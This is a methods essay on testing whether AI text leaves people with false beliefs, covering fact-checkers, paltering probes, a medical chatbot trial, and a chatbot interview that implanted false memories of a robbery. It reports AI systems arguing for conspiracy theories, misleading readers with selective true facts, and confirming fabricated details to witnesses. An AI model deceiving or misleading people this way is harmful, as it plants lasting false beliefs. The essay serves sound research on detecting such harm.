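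### How accurate the claims were

When the model argued for a theory in Study 3, the fact-checking system rated 5.9% of its claims as false. Conversations in the first three studies contained about 40 claims on average, so this comes to two or three false claims per conversation. A single striking falsehood might persuade someone, so the whole rise of 4.55 points can't be attributed to true statements.

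The conversations in the top quarter by average accuracy give better evidence. In these, arguments for a theory still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3, which suggests that the model did not need many falsehoods to persuade people. But the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy. Some theories may come with more facts that are true but look suspicious, which would make conversations about them both more accurate and more persuasive. A conversation with a high average can also include an important false claim. In a follow-up, researchers could remove every false claim from the transcripts and give the edited versions to new readers.

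These results all depend on the fact-checker's accuracy. One language model split each reply into separate claims, and Perplexity's Sonar, a language model that searches the web, rated each claim. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared Sonar with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Sonar's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. This comparison favors Sonar, because averaging three people's ratings removes some of their individual errors. Compared with one professional at a time, Sonar's correlation was 0.69, which is still higher than the professionals' correlation with one another.

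Sonar did much better on easy articles than on hard ones. Lin and colleagues measured how well its ratings separated true articles from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 on the 114 articles where all three professionals agreed and 0.79 on the 93 where they did not. The lower score is probably the better guide to how it would do on conspiracy theories, which are full of claims about secret motives and disputed documents.

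Lin and colleagues also showed 801 Democrats and Republicans 80 AI statements from conversations about the 2024 presidential election, along with Sonar's verdicts. For every statement, participants on average agreed with the verdict. This is weak support, because they saw the verdict before they judged it, and the headline experiment showed how strongly an AI verdict can move people's ratings. It is better to have professionals rate the AI messages themselves, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did with two fact-checkers and a sample of 198 messages.

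Even a perfect fact-checker of this kind would miss paltering, because it rates each claim separately.

### Asking about the implied conclusion

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish paltering (misleading someone with true statements) from lying by commission (saying something false) and lying by omission (staying silent about something relevant). In their example, a recruiter with only one suitable candidate for a job tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest had interviews. Both statements are true, but they suggest that the recruiter has good alternatives if she turns the job down.

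If researchers asked the candidate how many people applied, she would answer correctly and seem well informed. To learn whether she was misled, they would have to ask her whether the recruiter has anyone else to hire. In general, when each sentence in a text is true, the key test question has to ask about the conclusion that the text implies.

True statements can also mislead by accident. *When intents to educate can misinform* (Powell, Bian and Markman, 2020) tested explanations from the American Diabetes Association's website. One began with the statement that diabetes does not make people more likely to get a cold or another illness. It mentioned only afterwards that people with diabetes who catch flu are more likely to develop serious complications. Readers of the website's explanations did worse on a test of diabetes knowledge. The researchers then reordered and trimmed the explanations,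 keeping the content as close to the original as they could, and people learned from the new versions.

Powell and colleagues note that some of the original wording was false if read broadly, since "another illness" could include pneumonia, which is more common among people with diabetes. Still, the experiment shows how much order and emphasis can matter. It also shows why a belief test doesn't need to establish a motive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which sorts misleading AI text into categories, defines paltering as true statements intended to mislead. But readers of the diabetes website came away with false beliefs even though nobody seems to have intended to mislead them.

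### An example with a supplement

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether an invented supplement called Velorin is good for memory. The system answers that people who took Velorin for 12 weeks improved their scores on a memory test by 8%, and that the manufacturer tests every batch for purity. Both statements are true. The answer leaves out that people who took a placebo also improved by 8%, because everyone had practised the test.

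The experimenters randomly assign 300 people to three groups of 100. One group reads this selective answer, another reads an honest version that mentions the placebo result, and the third reads nothing about Velorin. Everyone then says whether they agree with three statements. The numbers below are made up.

| Probe | Selective answer | Honest answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact: "Memory scores rose among people who took Velorin in a trial." | 90% | 91% | 40% |
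| Implied conclusion: "Taking Velorin improves memory." | 64% | 30% | 28% |
| Unrelated filler: "Velorin has to be kept in a refrigerator." | 15% | 14% | 14% |

The selective answer looks excellent on the stated-fact probe, where its readers are right 90% of the time, much more often than people who read nothing. This probe does show that people read and understood the text, but only the implied-conclusion probe detects the harm, which is 34 percentage points (64 − 30) compared with the honest answer. The filler shows that readers of the selective answer were not just agreeing with everything.

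The filler statement can't be too closely related to the subject. "Velorin helps people sleep" would be a poor choice, because someone who now thinks well of Velorin might guess that it helps with sleep too. Experimenters could then mistake an effect of the misleading answer for a tendency to agree with any statement.

The wording of the critical item also matters. "Velorin might help memory" is too weak, because a careful reader could agree with it without being wrong. "Velorin prevents dementia" goes well beyond what the answer implies, so low agreement would reveal little. In research on memory for sentences, people who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block often infer that the block broke. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* describes a simple way to tell an implied conclusion from a stated one, which is to add the opposite with "but not". The champion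 could have hit the block but not broken it, so the sentence only implies the break. Similarly, scores could have risen among people taking Velorin but not because of Velorin, so the answer only implies that Velorin caused the rise.

Experimenters could add a fourth group that reads the false conclusion stated outright. Harris and colleagues made this comparison with advertising slogans, which said that a remedy called Eradicold either "cures the flu" or only "fights the flu". With Velorin, the comparison would show how much of a plain lie's effect the selective answer produces.

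The probe itself can prompt the false belief it is meant to detect, and none of these groups fully solves this problem. In *Consumer Involvement and Deception*, Johar studied advertisements with incomplete comparisons, such as calling a product "better" without saying what it is better than. People who paid close attention tended to fill in the missing part as they read, but those who paid less attention sometimes did so only when a researcher asked them, which made it look as if the advertisement had already deceived them. Likewise, someone who skimmed the Velorin answer might not conclude that Velorin improves memory until they see the probe. One remedy is to ask people, before showing them any statements, to describe what they learned in their own words.

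### Where the probes come from

The experimenters wrote the Velorin text themselves, so they knew exactly what it left out. A live conversation is harder to test because nobody knows beforehand what the model will tell each person.

Researchers can set their test questions in advance. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* used set questions about common misconceptions in economics, which people answered before and after three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT. Everyone assigned to a topic gets the same question, so their answers are easy to compare, and they can rate their belief before the conversation. But set questions miss any false belief that the researchers did not expect.

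Another method is to draw the probes from the text after the model has written it. This works well when people read a fixed text, because all readers can get the same questions. In a dialogue, a person or program has to write new probes for each participant, and people in a control arm have to answer the same probes for comparison. Nobody can rate these probes before the dialogue.

A program that only lists the claims in a text would also produce the wrong questions for testing paltering. In Study 3, it would generate about 40 questions per conversation, almost all about true statements. Researchers also need to know what the text left out. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for how language models slant factual material towards a goal, provides a set of evidence statements for each scenario. Researchers can compare an answer with a set like this and base the critical items on what the answer omits.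 They may still overlook an implication that ordinary readers notice.

Costello and colleagues used claims supplied by the participants. This makes the probe relevant to each person and lets researchers study hundreds of theories. But the researchers don't know for certain that every theory is false, and they average ratings of very different statements. The AI tool that restates a theory may also make it a little broader or narrower than the person intended.

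Ratings of participants' own claims can also miss new beliefs. In one Study 1 conversation, the theory was that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model also talked about damage to health and the environment, and the participant ended up alarmed about harm to people, animals and the planet. The participant's rating rose from 49 to 99, but it covered only the claim about behaviour. Measuring the beliefs about health would have required additional probes.

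The study included a general questionnaire with 15 fixed items about other conspiracies. Agreement with these items rose after the model argued for a theory and fell after it argued against one. This suggests that the effects spread beyond the theory under discussion, but the questionnaire covers conspiracies in general and doesn't measure which specific claims people picked up.

It is probably best to combine these methods. Participants would rate their own claim before and after the conversation, and would also rate a few implied conclusions taken from it and some fixed fillers.

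### Newer models, and what people would post

GPT-4o was already old by July 2026, when the version of the paper with all four studies came out. Study 4 used four frontier models from 2026, and their results differed. A figure such as 13.6 points therefore describes one model with one set of instructions and is not a general measure of how persuasive AI is.

A model may raise belief less than others because it refuses more often or because its arguments are worse. In Study 3, refusals lowered belief, so a model that refuses some requests and argues well on the rest could have the same average effect on belief as a model that always argues badly. Researchers should report how often each model complied and how far belief moved when it did.

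In Study 4, Costello and colleagues also used mock social media posts to study sharing, and found a gap between what people privately believed and what they would post. The gap makes sense because posting is public. The researchers cite earlier work in which sharing false news hurt people's reputations, so someone may believe a theory without sharing it. They also cite evidence that people share less misinformation when something draws their attention to accuracy, which suggests that some people post things without having decided whether they are true.

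Willingness to share is therefore a poor substitute for a belief test. Of the 34 extra people in the invented example who believe that Velorin improves memory, perhaps only 5 would post about it. A study that measured only sharing would miss the other 29, who may still buy the capsules. Sharing is still worth measuring because it affects how many other people see a false claim. Survey answers are useful here because earlier studies found that people's stated willingness to share political news correlates with what they share on Twitter.

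## Free answers and fixed choices: people using chatbots for medical advice

The headline and conspiracy experiments asked people to rate a statement. Researchers can also ask an open question, which people answer in their own words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used both an open question and a fixed list of choices in the same trial. People who used a chatbot were no better than a control group at choosing which health service to contact, and worse at naming what might be wrong.

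### How the trial worked

The 1,298 participants lived in the UK, and each worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as if they were the patient. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which information was important.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary searching rather than with no help. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

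Participants first chose the service they needed from five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They then explained the choice in their own words and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. They could see both questions throughout, so they knew what to ask the chatbot. Showing the questions is fine when testing whether a chatbot helps with a task, but a test of whether it misleads people should hide them until the conversation is over.

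Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. A free answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

### The gap between the models and their users

The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, with no person involved.

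| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking with a participant | Chose the right service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With each of these models, fewer than 34.5% of users named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right service. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right service, and 43.0% of all answers were right.

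In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the information the chatbot needed. People also left some of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

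Models outscored users by about 60 percentage points on naming conditions and by about 13 on choosing a service. The scoring probably explains part of this difference. An answer needed only one correct condition, which favours long lists, and a model may list more conditions than a person will bother to type. The choice of service had five options, so random guessing would score about 20% and users had less room to fall behind.

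The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But GPT-4o and the others already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would not have closed most of the gap. A chatbot that asks better questions might close most of it, but testing that requires real people. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario had no relationship with how well real people did on it.

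### What each kind of question detects

Bean and colleagues measured whether people got the right answer, and they did not mark people down for also listing wrong conditions. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions per answer, and about 61% of these were not on the doctors' list, or roughly 0.8 per answer (1.33 × 0.613). Someone who wrote "gallstones or stomach cancer" in the gallstones scenario would be marked correct, even if the chatbot had just made them wrongly fear cancer.

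A belief test would also count the wrong conditions people named, compare the groups, and check which of those conditions the chatbot had suggested. The main advantage of free answers is that researchers don't have to predict which wrong conditions a chatbot will suggest, such as stomach cancer.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't write "stomach cancer" may have rejected the idea, or may half believe it and not think it worth typing. People also answer only the question they are given, so a participant asked about conditions could believe that a dangerous headache can wait until morning and never write it down.

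The list of services records that belief because everyone has to pick an option. It also shows whether people's wrong choices were too urgent or not urgent enough. All four groups tended to choose a less urgent service than the doctors did. This matters more than the percentage of right answers because the delay could kill someone.

The disadvantage is guessing. The list had no "don't know" option, so people with no idea still had to choose. Suppose that 28.75% of people knew the right service and everyone else picked one of the five at random:

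28.75 + 71.25 ÷ 5 = 43.0%

This equals the score in the trial. Real people don't guess evenly, so 28.75% is not an estimate of how many knew the answer, but the calculation shows how little we can learn from a score of 43% alone. Fixed choices also supply the wording of the answer, and reading a false option can lead people to believe it, as the next section describes.

### Turning free answers into numbers

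Researchers need a written rule for deciding which free answers express the false belief. In Connor Desai and Reimers's *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2018), for example, participants read messages about a warehouse fire, one of which suggested that oil paint and gas cylinders carelessly stored in a closet were to blame. Some participants later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions such as "Why did the fire spread so quickly?"

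An answer scored 1 if it stated or strongly implied that the paint and gas cylinders had contributed to the fire, and 0 otherwise. "Fire spread quickly due to gas cylinder explosion" scored 1. An answer that only mentioned "a lot of flammable things in the shop" scored 0, because a warehouse full of paper is flammable anyway. This strict rule misses some people who hold the belief, but hardly anyone who hadn't read about the gas cylinders would score 1 by accident.

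The coders should be blind to which group an answer came from. A coder who knows that someone used a misleading chatbot may read a vague answer as a sign of a false belief. The researchers can remove the group labels, shuffle the answers, and delete phrases such as "the chatbot told me".

At least two people should code the same answers independently. Simple agreement is a poor measure of how well they did, because two coders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

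kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Connor Desai and Reimers report agreement of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.76. Those figures fit a simple case in which two coders read 100 answers and each marks 50 as false beliefs. If the coders chose their 50 at random, both would mark an answer as a false belief 25% of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

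Now suppose that the false belief is rare and each coder marks only 10 of the 100 answers. Both coders mark 4 of the same answers and neither marks 84, so they still agree 88% of the time. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.06 ÷ 0.18 = 0.33. The unexpected false beliefs that make free answers worth collecting are usually rare, so researchers should report kappa for each belief as well as overall.

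Software can do some of this work. Bean and colleagues used a program that accepted a condition if its spelling differed from one on the doctors' list by no more than 20% of the characters. They chose that limit by hand-scoring 200 answers, of which the program wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. It would probably do slightly worse on new answers, since they picked the limit that worked best on those 200. Matching by spelling can also confuse different conditions, such as "hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism", which are opposite disorders with names that differ by two letters. Neither was the subject of a scenario, but a study of thyroid advice would need a different method.

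A language model can recognise meaning as well as spelling. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o list the conditions mentioned in each conversation and each final answer, and used these lists to calculate the averages of 2.21 and 1.33. They still used the doctors' list to decide which conditions were correct. This was sensible, because a model that judged the medicine itself might share the chatbot's mistakes. However, the hand check they describe covered the spelling program, not GPT-4o's lists.

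Two people can check a language model's coding by coding a random sample of answers blind and comparing their codes with the model's, separately for each group. Suppose that 30% of chatbot users and 10% of the control group express a false belief, and the model misses a fifth of these answers in both groups. The measured rates are then 24% and 8%, so the measured effect is 16 points instead of 20. If the model misses a fifth only among the chatbot users, perhaps because they write longer answers, the measured effect is 14 points. If it misses a fifth only in the control group, the measured effect is 22 points.

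### The same question in two formats

The two questions in the medical trial differ in subject as well as format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of format. Connor Desai and Reimers isolated that effect by randomly assigning people to an open or a closed version of the questions about the fire. In the closed version, people divided ten points among four possible explanations, including the paint and gas cylinders.

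People in both versions kept using the false explanation after reading the correction. It is less clear whether the correction helped at all. In the first experiment, with 153 people, it significantly reduced use of the false explanation in the open version but not in the closed one. In the second, with 323 people, it did so in the closed version but not in the open one. Connor Desai and Reimers attribute this to the small groups, which is reasonable, since a real effect of the format would be unlikely to reverse between experiments. The two versions also have different scales (answers out of 6 and points out of 60), so the scores don't show which format detects more false belief.

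In one closed question, people chose from four options for what had been in the closet before the fire. Only about a quarter of those who had read that the closet was empty chose that answer, no more than would be expected from guessing. The false answer was among the options, and seeing it again may have made it feel familiar.

Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, a working paper on political misinformation, compared two kinds of fixed question. Half of the people in an online survey picked one answer from a list of four, with a "don't know" option. The others rated each of the four statements separately from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). The paper treats all three of these statements as false:

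| Statement | Picked from the list | Rated 10 | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act replaces private health insurance with a "single payer" system | 18.6% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Greenhouse gases cause lung cancer | 0.5% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Greenhouse gases damage the ozone layer | 59.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% |

The list showed at least twice as much false belief about health insurance as the ratings did, but it missed almost all of the false belief about lung cancer. People could pick only one answer about greenhouse gases, and most picked damage to the ozone layer, so those who also believed the gases cause lung cancer were not counted as believing it. On health insurance, many people who picked the false answer were probably not sure of it, and the ratings count only people who were sure or nearly sure.

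The ozone statement is also a poor critical item, because some greenhouse gases, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once used in refrigerators, do damage the ozone layer. To find out how many people hold each of several false beliefs, researchers should ask about each belief separately and make sure it is false.

### Guessing and "don't know"

A "don't know" option gives people an alternative to guessing. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, tested this with nine questions about common misinformation, such as where Barack Obama was born. Some people got versions typical of commercial polls, without a "don't know" option. Others got the option and were told in an introduction that it was fine not to know. Correct answers were 6 to 8 percentage points less common in the versions with the option and introduction than in the version that most encouraged guessing.

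This suggests that some correct answers in ordinary polls are lucky guesses. But participants got the option and the introduction together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Shen and colleagues also counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, which hides the share of people who chose the falsehood, the most important number in a belief test.

A control arm corrects for some of the guessing, because people in both groups guess. It doesn't correct for any effect the AI answer has on how willing people are to guess. Suppose nobody in either group knows whether a drug is safe during pregnancy. In the control arm, 60% say "don't know" and the rest split evenly, so 20% choose the false answer. People who have just read a fluent but uninformative AI answer feel better informed, and only 20% say "don't know". If the rest again split evenly, 40% choose the false answer. The measured rate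 of false belief has doubled, although the AI answer didn't make the falsehood more convincing to anyone. The rate of correct answers has doubled too, so researchers should report correct, false and "don't know" answers separately.

Even when a survey offers a "don't know" option, not everyone who picks a false answer firmly believes it. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, distinguishes blind guesses from "miseducated" ones, which people work out on the spot from something loosely relevant. In follow-up surveys, people who had been 100% certain of a false answer gave it an average probability of about 0.75, compared with about 0.95 for people who had been equally certain of a correct answer. Graham concludes that "don't know" options filter out blind guesses well but do not leave only firm believers. *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?* likewise found, in two representative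 surveys of Americans, that confidently held false beliefs were far less common than wrong answers.

A belief test should still count guesses based on misleading information. If people who read a misleading AI answer make these guesses more often than the control group, the guesses came from the answer, and people may act on them. But this doesn't mean that everyone who guesses this way is convinced.

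Agree-or-disagree questions also encourage yes-saying, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, which filler items detect. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* shows that this tendency raises the measured rate of false belief when agreeing means endorsing the falsehood. Asking people to choose between two opposing statements avoids most of the problem.

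### Free answers first, fixed choices second

Researchers can get most of the benefits of both formats by asking the open question first, then the fixed questions, without letting participants go back. The order matters because a fixed question can change what people believe. Clifford and Sullivan (2023), in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, found that one agree-or-disagree question about a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 3.2 percentage points a week later, while a choice between two explanations had no such effect.

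The medical trial contains a good case for this design. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. In a hypothetical study, researchers show the bad advice to 100 people and the good advice to another 100. They first ask what is probably causing the headache and what the patient should do. They then ask whether a sudden, severe headache can wait until morning or needs emergency care, with a "don't know" option.

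| Answer | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the headache can wait | 30 | 6 |
| Chose "can wait" from the list | 48 | 20 |
| Wrote that painkillers would be dangerous | 9 | 0 |

The effect is 24 percentage points in the free answers and 28 in the fixed ones, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the format. The belief is clearest in people who wrote that the headache could wait and then chose the same answer from the list. Those who only chose it from the list include guessers, people with a weak belief, and people who didn't think to write it down. The researchers hadn't planned a question about painkillers, but they can add one for the next group of participants to find out whether more than nine people in a hundred hold the belief about painkillers.

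Typing answers takes participants extra time. In the first fire experiment, the open version took a median of 11 minutes and the closed version 9. Two extra minutes for 1,000 participants is about 33 hours of paid time. If a coder needs 30 seconds per answer, two coders would spend nearly 17 hours in total on one open question. They would spend a little over 3 hours if they coded only 200 answers, to check a language model that codes the rest.

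Some people also quit when they have to type answers. In the second closed version of the fire study, more than 4% of participants answered all the fixed questions and then quit at the last two, which were open. Connor Desai and Reimers recommend telling people before they begin that they will have to type answers. The warning also protects the comparison, because people who quit can make the groups different only if they quit after random assignment.

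The open question may affect the fixed answers. Someone who has just written that the headache can wait may choose the matching option to be consistent, or may notice while writing that the advice makes no sense. Researchers can measure this effect by having a random half of each group skip the open question. If the fixed answers are similar in both halves, the open question has done little to change them.

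<!-- For the editor: the researcher's question whether the journal version of Bean et al. (S1) may be used has no recorded answer. This section relies on it, so please confirm before publication. -->

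## False memories after a chatbot interview, tested at once and a week later

Most of the AI experiments described so far tested people within minutes. A false belief does more harm if it lasts, so researchers also need to test people days or weeks later. But an early test can change how people answer a later one. In the study of chatbot interviews that Loftus co-authored, Chan and colleagues gave people the same memory test immediately and a week later. They found that a chatbot can produce many false memories, but their results leave it unclear how much of the effect lasted.

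### The robbery interviews

The 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. They then played a short game of Pac-Man, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four groups. The control group had no interview. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form, five of them misleading. The other two groups answered the same questions from an "AI police chatbot". One group had a scripted chatbot that only asked the questions, and the other had a generative chatbot, run on GPT-4, that also commented on the answers.

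One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, but the robbers had arrived on foot. When one participant said yes, the generative chatbot confirmed this, mentioned the car again, and said the camera had probably recorded the car and possibly the robbers' faces. Another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the participant later reported seeing one.

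The researchers had instructed the chatbot to respond like this. The experiment therefore measures what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to mislead witnesses, not how often ordinary chatbots distort memories. It also can't show which part of the replies caused the false memories, because the generative chatbot repeated the falsehood, confirmed it and added details. Comparing it with a scripted chatbot that always replied "Your answer is correct" would show whether a language model has any effect beyond that confirmation.

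### From ratings to false memories

After another short distraction task, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from 1 ("Definitely No") to 7 ("Definitely Yes"). The five critical items asked whether people had seen the robbers arrive by car, a robber threaten a customer with a knife, a robber put cash into a backpack, a robber in a brown hoodie, and a robber with a tattoo. Any rating above 4 counted as a false memory, so a 5 counted as much as a 7, and someone who moved from 4 to 5 during the week was counted as gaining a false memory.

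People interviewed by the generative chatbot gave 91 false answers out of 250, or 36.4%, an average of 1.82 false memories each out of a possible five. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36.4% as the share of responses that were false and sometimes as the share of users who were misled. Only the share of responses can be right, since 36.4% of the group's 50 people would be 18.2 people.

The share of people with at least one false memory was much higher. The average and standard deviation of the scores imply that at least 35 of the 50 people (70%) gave one or more false answers. Both percentages describe the same result, so a study that reports only one should state clearly which it is.

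### The results after a week

Everyone was invited back a week later to answer the same 25 questions.

| Group | False answers at once | False answers after a week | Excess over control at once | Excess over control after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
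| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

The generative chatbot's rate hardly changed, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. But the control group's rate nearly doubled. The gap between the two, which is the better measure of the chatbot's effect, therefore fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.4 points.

In the immediate test, all three kinds of interview produced significantly more false memories than no interview, and the generative chatbot produced significantly more than the survey or the scripted chatbot. A week later, only the difference between the generative chatbot and no interview was significant. The other differences may still be real, because groups of about 50 people are too small to detect modest effects reliably. For the same reason, the 9.2-point fall in the generative chatbot's excess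 is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues did not test it.

The rate of false answers can also stay flat while individual answers change in both directions. In the control group, 89.2% of answers were not false at first, and the rate of false answers rose by 9.6 points over the next week. In the generative chatbot group, 63.6% were not false at first. If the same proportion of those had become false, the group's rate would have risen by about 7 points. It rose by only 0.4 points, so some people who were misled at first may have recovered while others made new mistakes. Chan and colleagues have published the raw data needed to count the changes in each direction.

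They also report that people in the generative chatbot group remained more confident in their false memories than the control group did. The confidence score is the rating minus 4 for a false memory and 0 otherwise, so each false memory scores at least 1. The control group's average in the immediate test was only 0.475, so the averages must include zeros for people or answers without false memories. A group with more false memories can therefore score higher even if its members are no surer of each one.

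### Why the control group's errors nearly doubled

The control group had no misleading interview, but it had taken the first test. Each critical item in that test mentioned something that was not in the video, and "yes" was always the false answer. Someone who had never thought about tattoos might take the question about a tattoo as a hint that a robber had one.

Loftus's 1975 experiment supports this explanation, because direct questions alone raised false answers by 7.2 percentage points, close to the 9.6-point rise in Chan and colleagues' control group. But forgetting might explain the control group's rise, since Chan and colleagues tested the same people at two different times. It can't explain Loftus's result, because she compared two groups after the same delay.

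Forgetting could produce the whole rise if people guess when they no longer remember. Suppose that people who remember a detail always answer correctly and everyone else says yes half the time. The control group's rates would then require guesses on 21.6% of the answers in the first test and 40.8% in the second:

21.6% ÷ 2 = 10.8%

40.8% ÷ 2 = 20.4%

People forgot some of what they saw. The control group's confidence in its true memories fell from 2.28 to 2.17 on a scale that ends at 3, a small but significant drop. Because the drop was so small, it seems unlikely that guessing nearly doubled, although people may forget how the robbers arrived sooner than they forget the main events.

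Chan and colleagues suggest source confusion, in which people remember a detail but not where it came from. A participant might correctly reject the car in the first test, find the idea of a car familiar a week later, and conclude that it was in the video. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found this kind of mistake among AI users, who misremember which of their ideas they created with AI and which without it. But during the experiment, the control group encountered the false details only in the first test, so if its members confused their sources, the test questions were probably still the cause.

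The control group's rise was probably a mixture of forgetting and suggestion from the test questions, with some luck in how the groups compare. If the test questions caused the rise by introducing false details, they should have had less effect on people whose interviews had already introduced those details. The chatbot groups fit this explanation, with rises of 1.6 and 0.4 points, but the survey group rose by 7.6 points after reading the same misleading questions that the scripted chatbot asked. Forgetting alone doesn't easily explain these results either, because it should affect all four groups. No group took only the later test, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

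### What wrong options do to later answers

Multiple-choice tests pose a similar problem because they show students several wrong answers, called lures, for every right one. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave people a multiple-choice test and later a general knowledge test in which they had to produce the answers themselves. The earlier test helped people remember correct answers. But people who had read more lures gave more of them as answers later, even though the researchers warned everyone not to guess.

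Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues (2010) found in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* that both the benefit and the harm of multiple-choice testing persisted after a week, though both were smaller.

Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) conclude that lures are more likely to do harm through faulty reasoning than by becoming familiar. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger, in *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, similarly attribute the harm to students choosing a wrong option and then believing it was correct. In the robbery experiment, someone might reason that robbers usually have a getaway car, answer yes, and later remember the answer as a fact. This would explain why early mistakes persist, but not the control group's rise, which requires new mistakes from people who had not answered yes the first time.

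Teachers can reduce the harm by telling students the right answers. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, students who got feedback on a multiple-choice test later gave fewer of its wrong options as answers, whether the feedback came immediately or after a delay. Researchers can't give feedback between two belief tests, because it would correct the false beliefs they are trying to track.

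Open questions avoid showing people lures, but repeating the questions can still affect memory. In one kind of experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later recall a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a review of these experiments, describes one in which false recall grew over three tests while recall of the real words did not. This may be because each attempt gave people more practice at recalling the list's theme than its exact words.

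### Repetition and early ratings

Repetition is a bigger concern with claims that people can't check against their own memory, such as the one about the tram line. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, note that one earlier exposure is enough, even for implausible claims such as that a sari is a short skirt worn by men in Scotland. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer with more repetition. A study that asks about the same falsehood every week could therefore strengthen belief in it.

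The effect of repetition fades over time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had people sort 64 trivia statements by topic, then rate the truth of some of them immediately and others after a day, a week and a month, mixed with new statements each time. On a seven-point scale, people rated the repeated statements 0.68 points higher than the new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. If source confusion caused the effect, it should grow instead, because people should become more likely to forget where they saw a statement as time passes. This is some evidence against source confusion as an explanation for the control group's late errors, but memories of a robbery may behave differently from beliefs about trivia.

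The size of the illusory truth effect also depends on what people do when they first see a statement. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.42 when people had first done an unrelated task with the statements, but only 0.10 when they had first judged whether the statements were true. Belief tests ask for that judgement, which should reduce the effect. However, Ye and colleagues write that this protection seems to disappear after about two days, so it might not help in a test a week later.

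They also note that repetition does not reliably increase belief in headlines phrased as questions. This fits Clifford and Sullivan's finding that asking people to agree or disagree with a statement spread a conspiracy belief, while asking them to choose between two explanations did not. Researchers who plan to test people more than once should therefore avoid presenting the falsehood as a plain statement.

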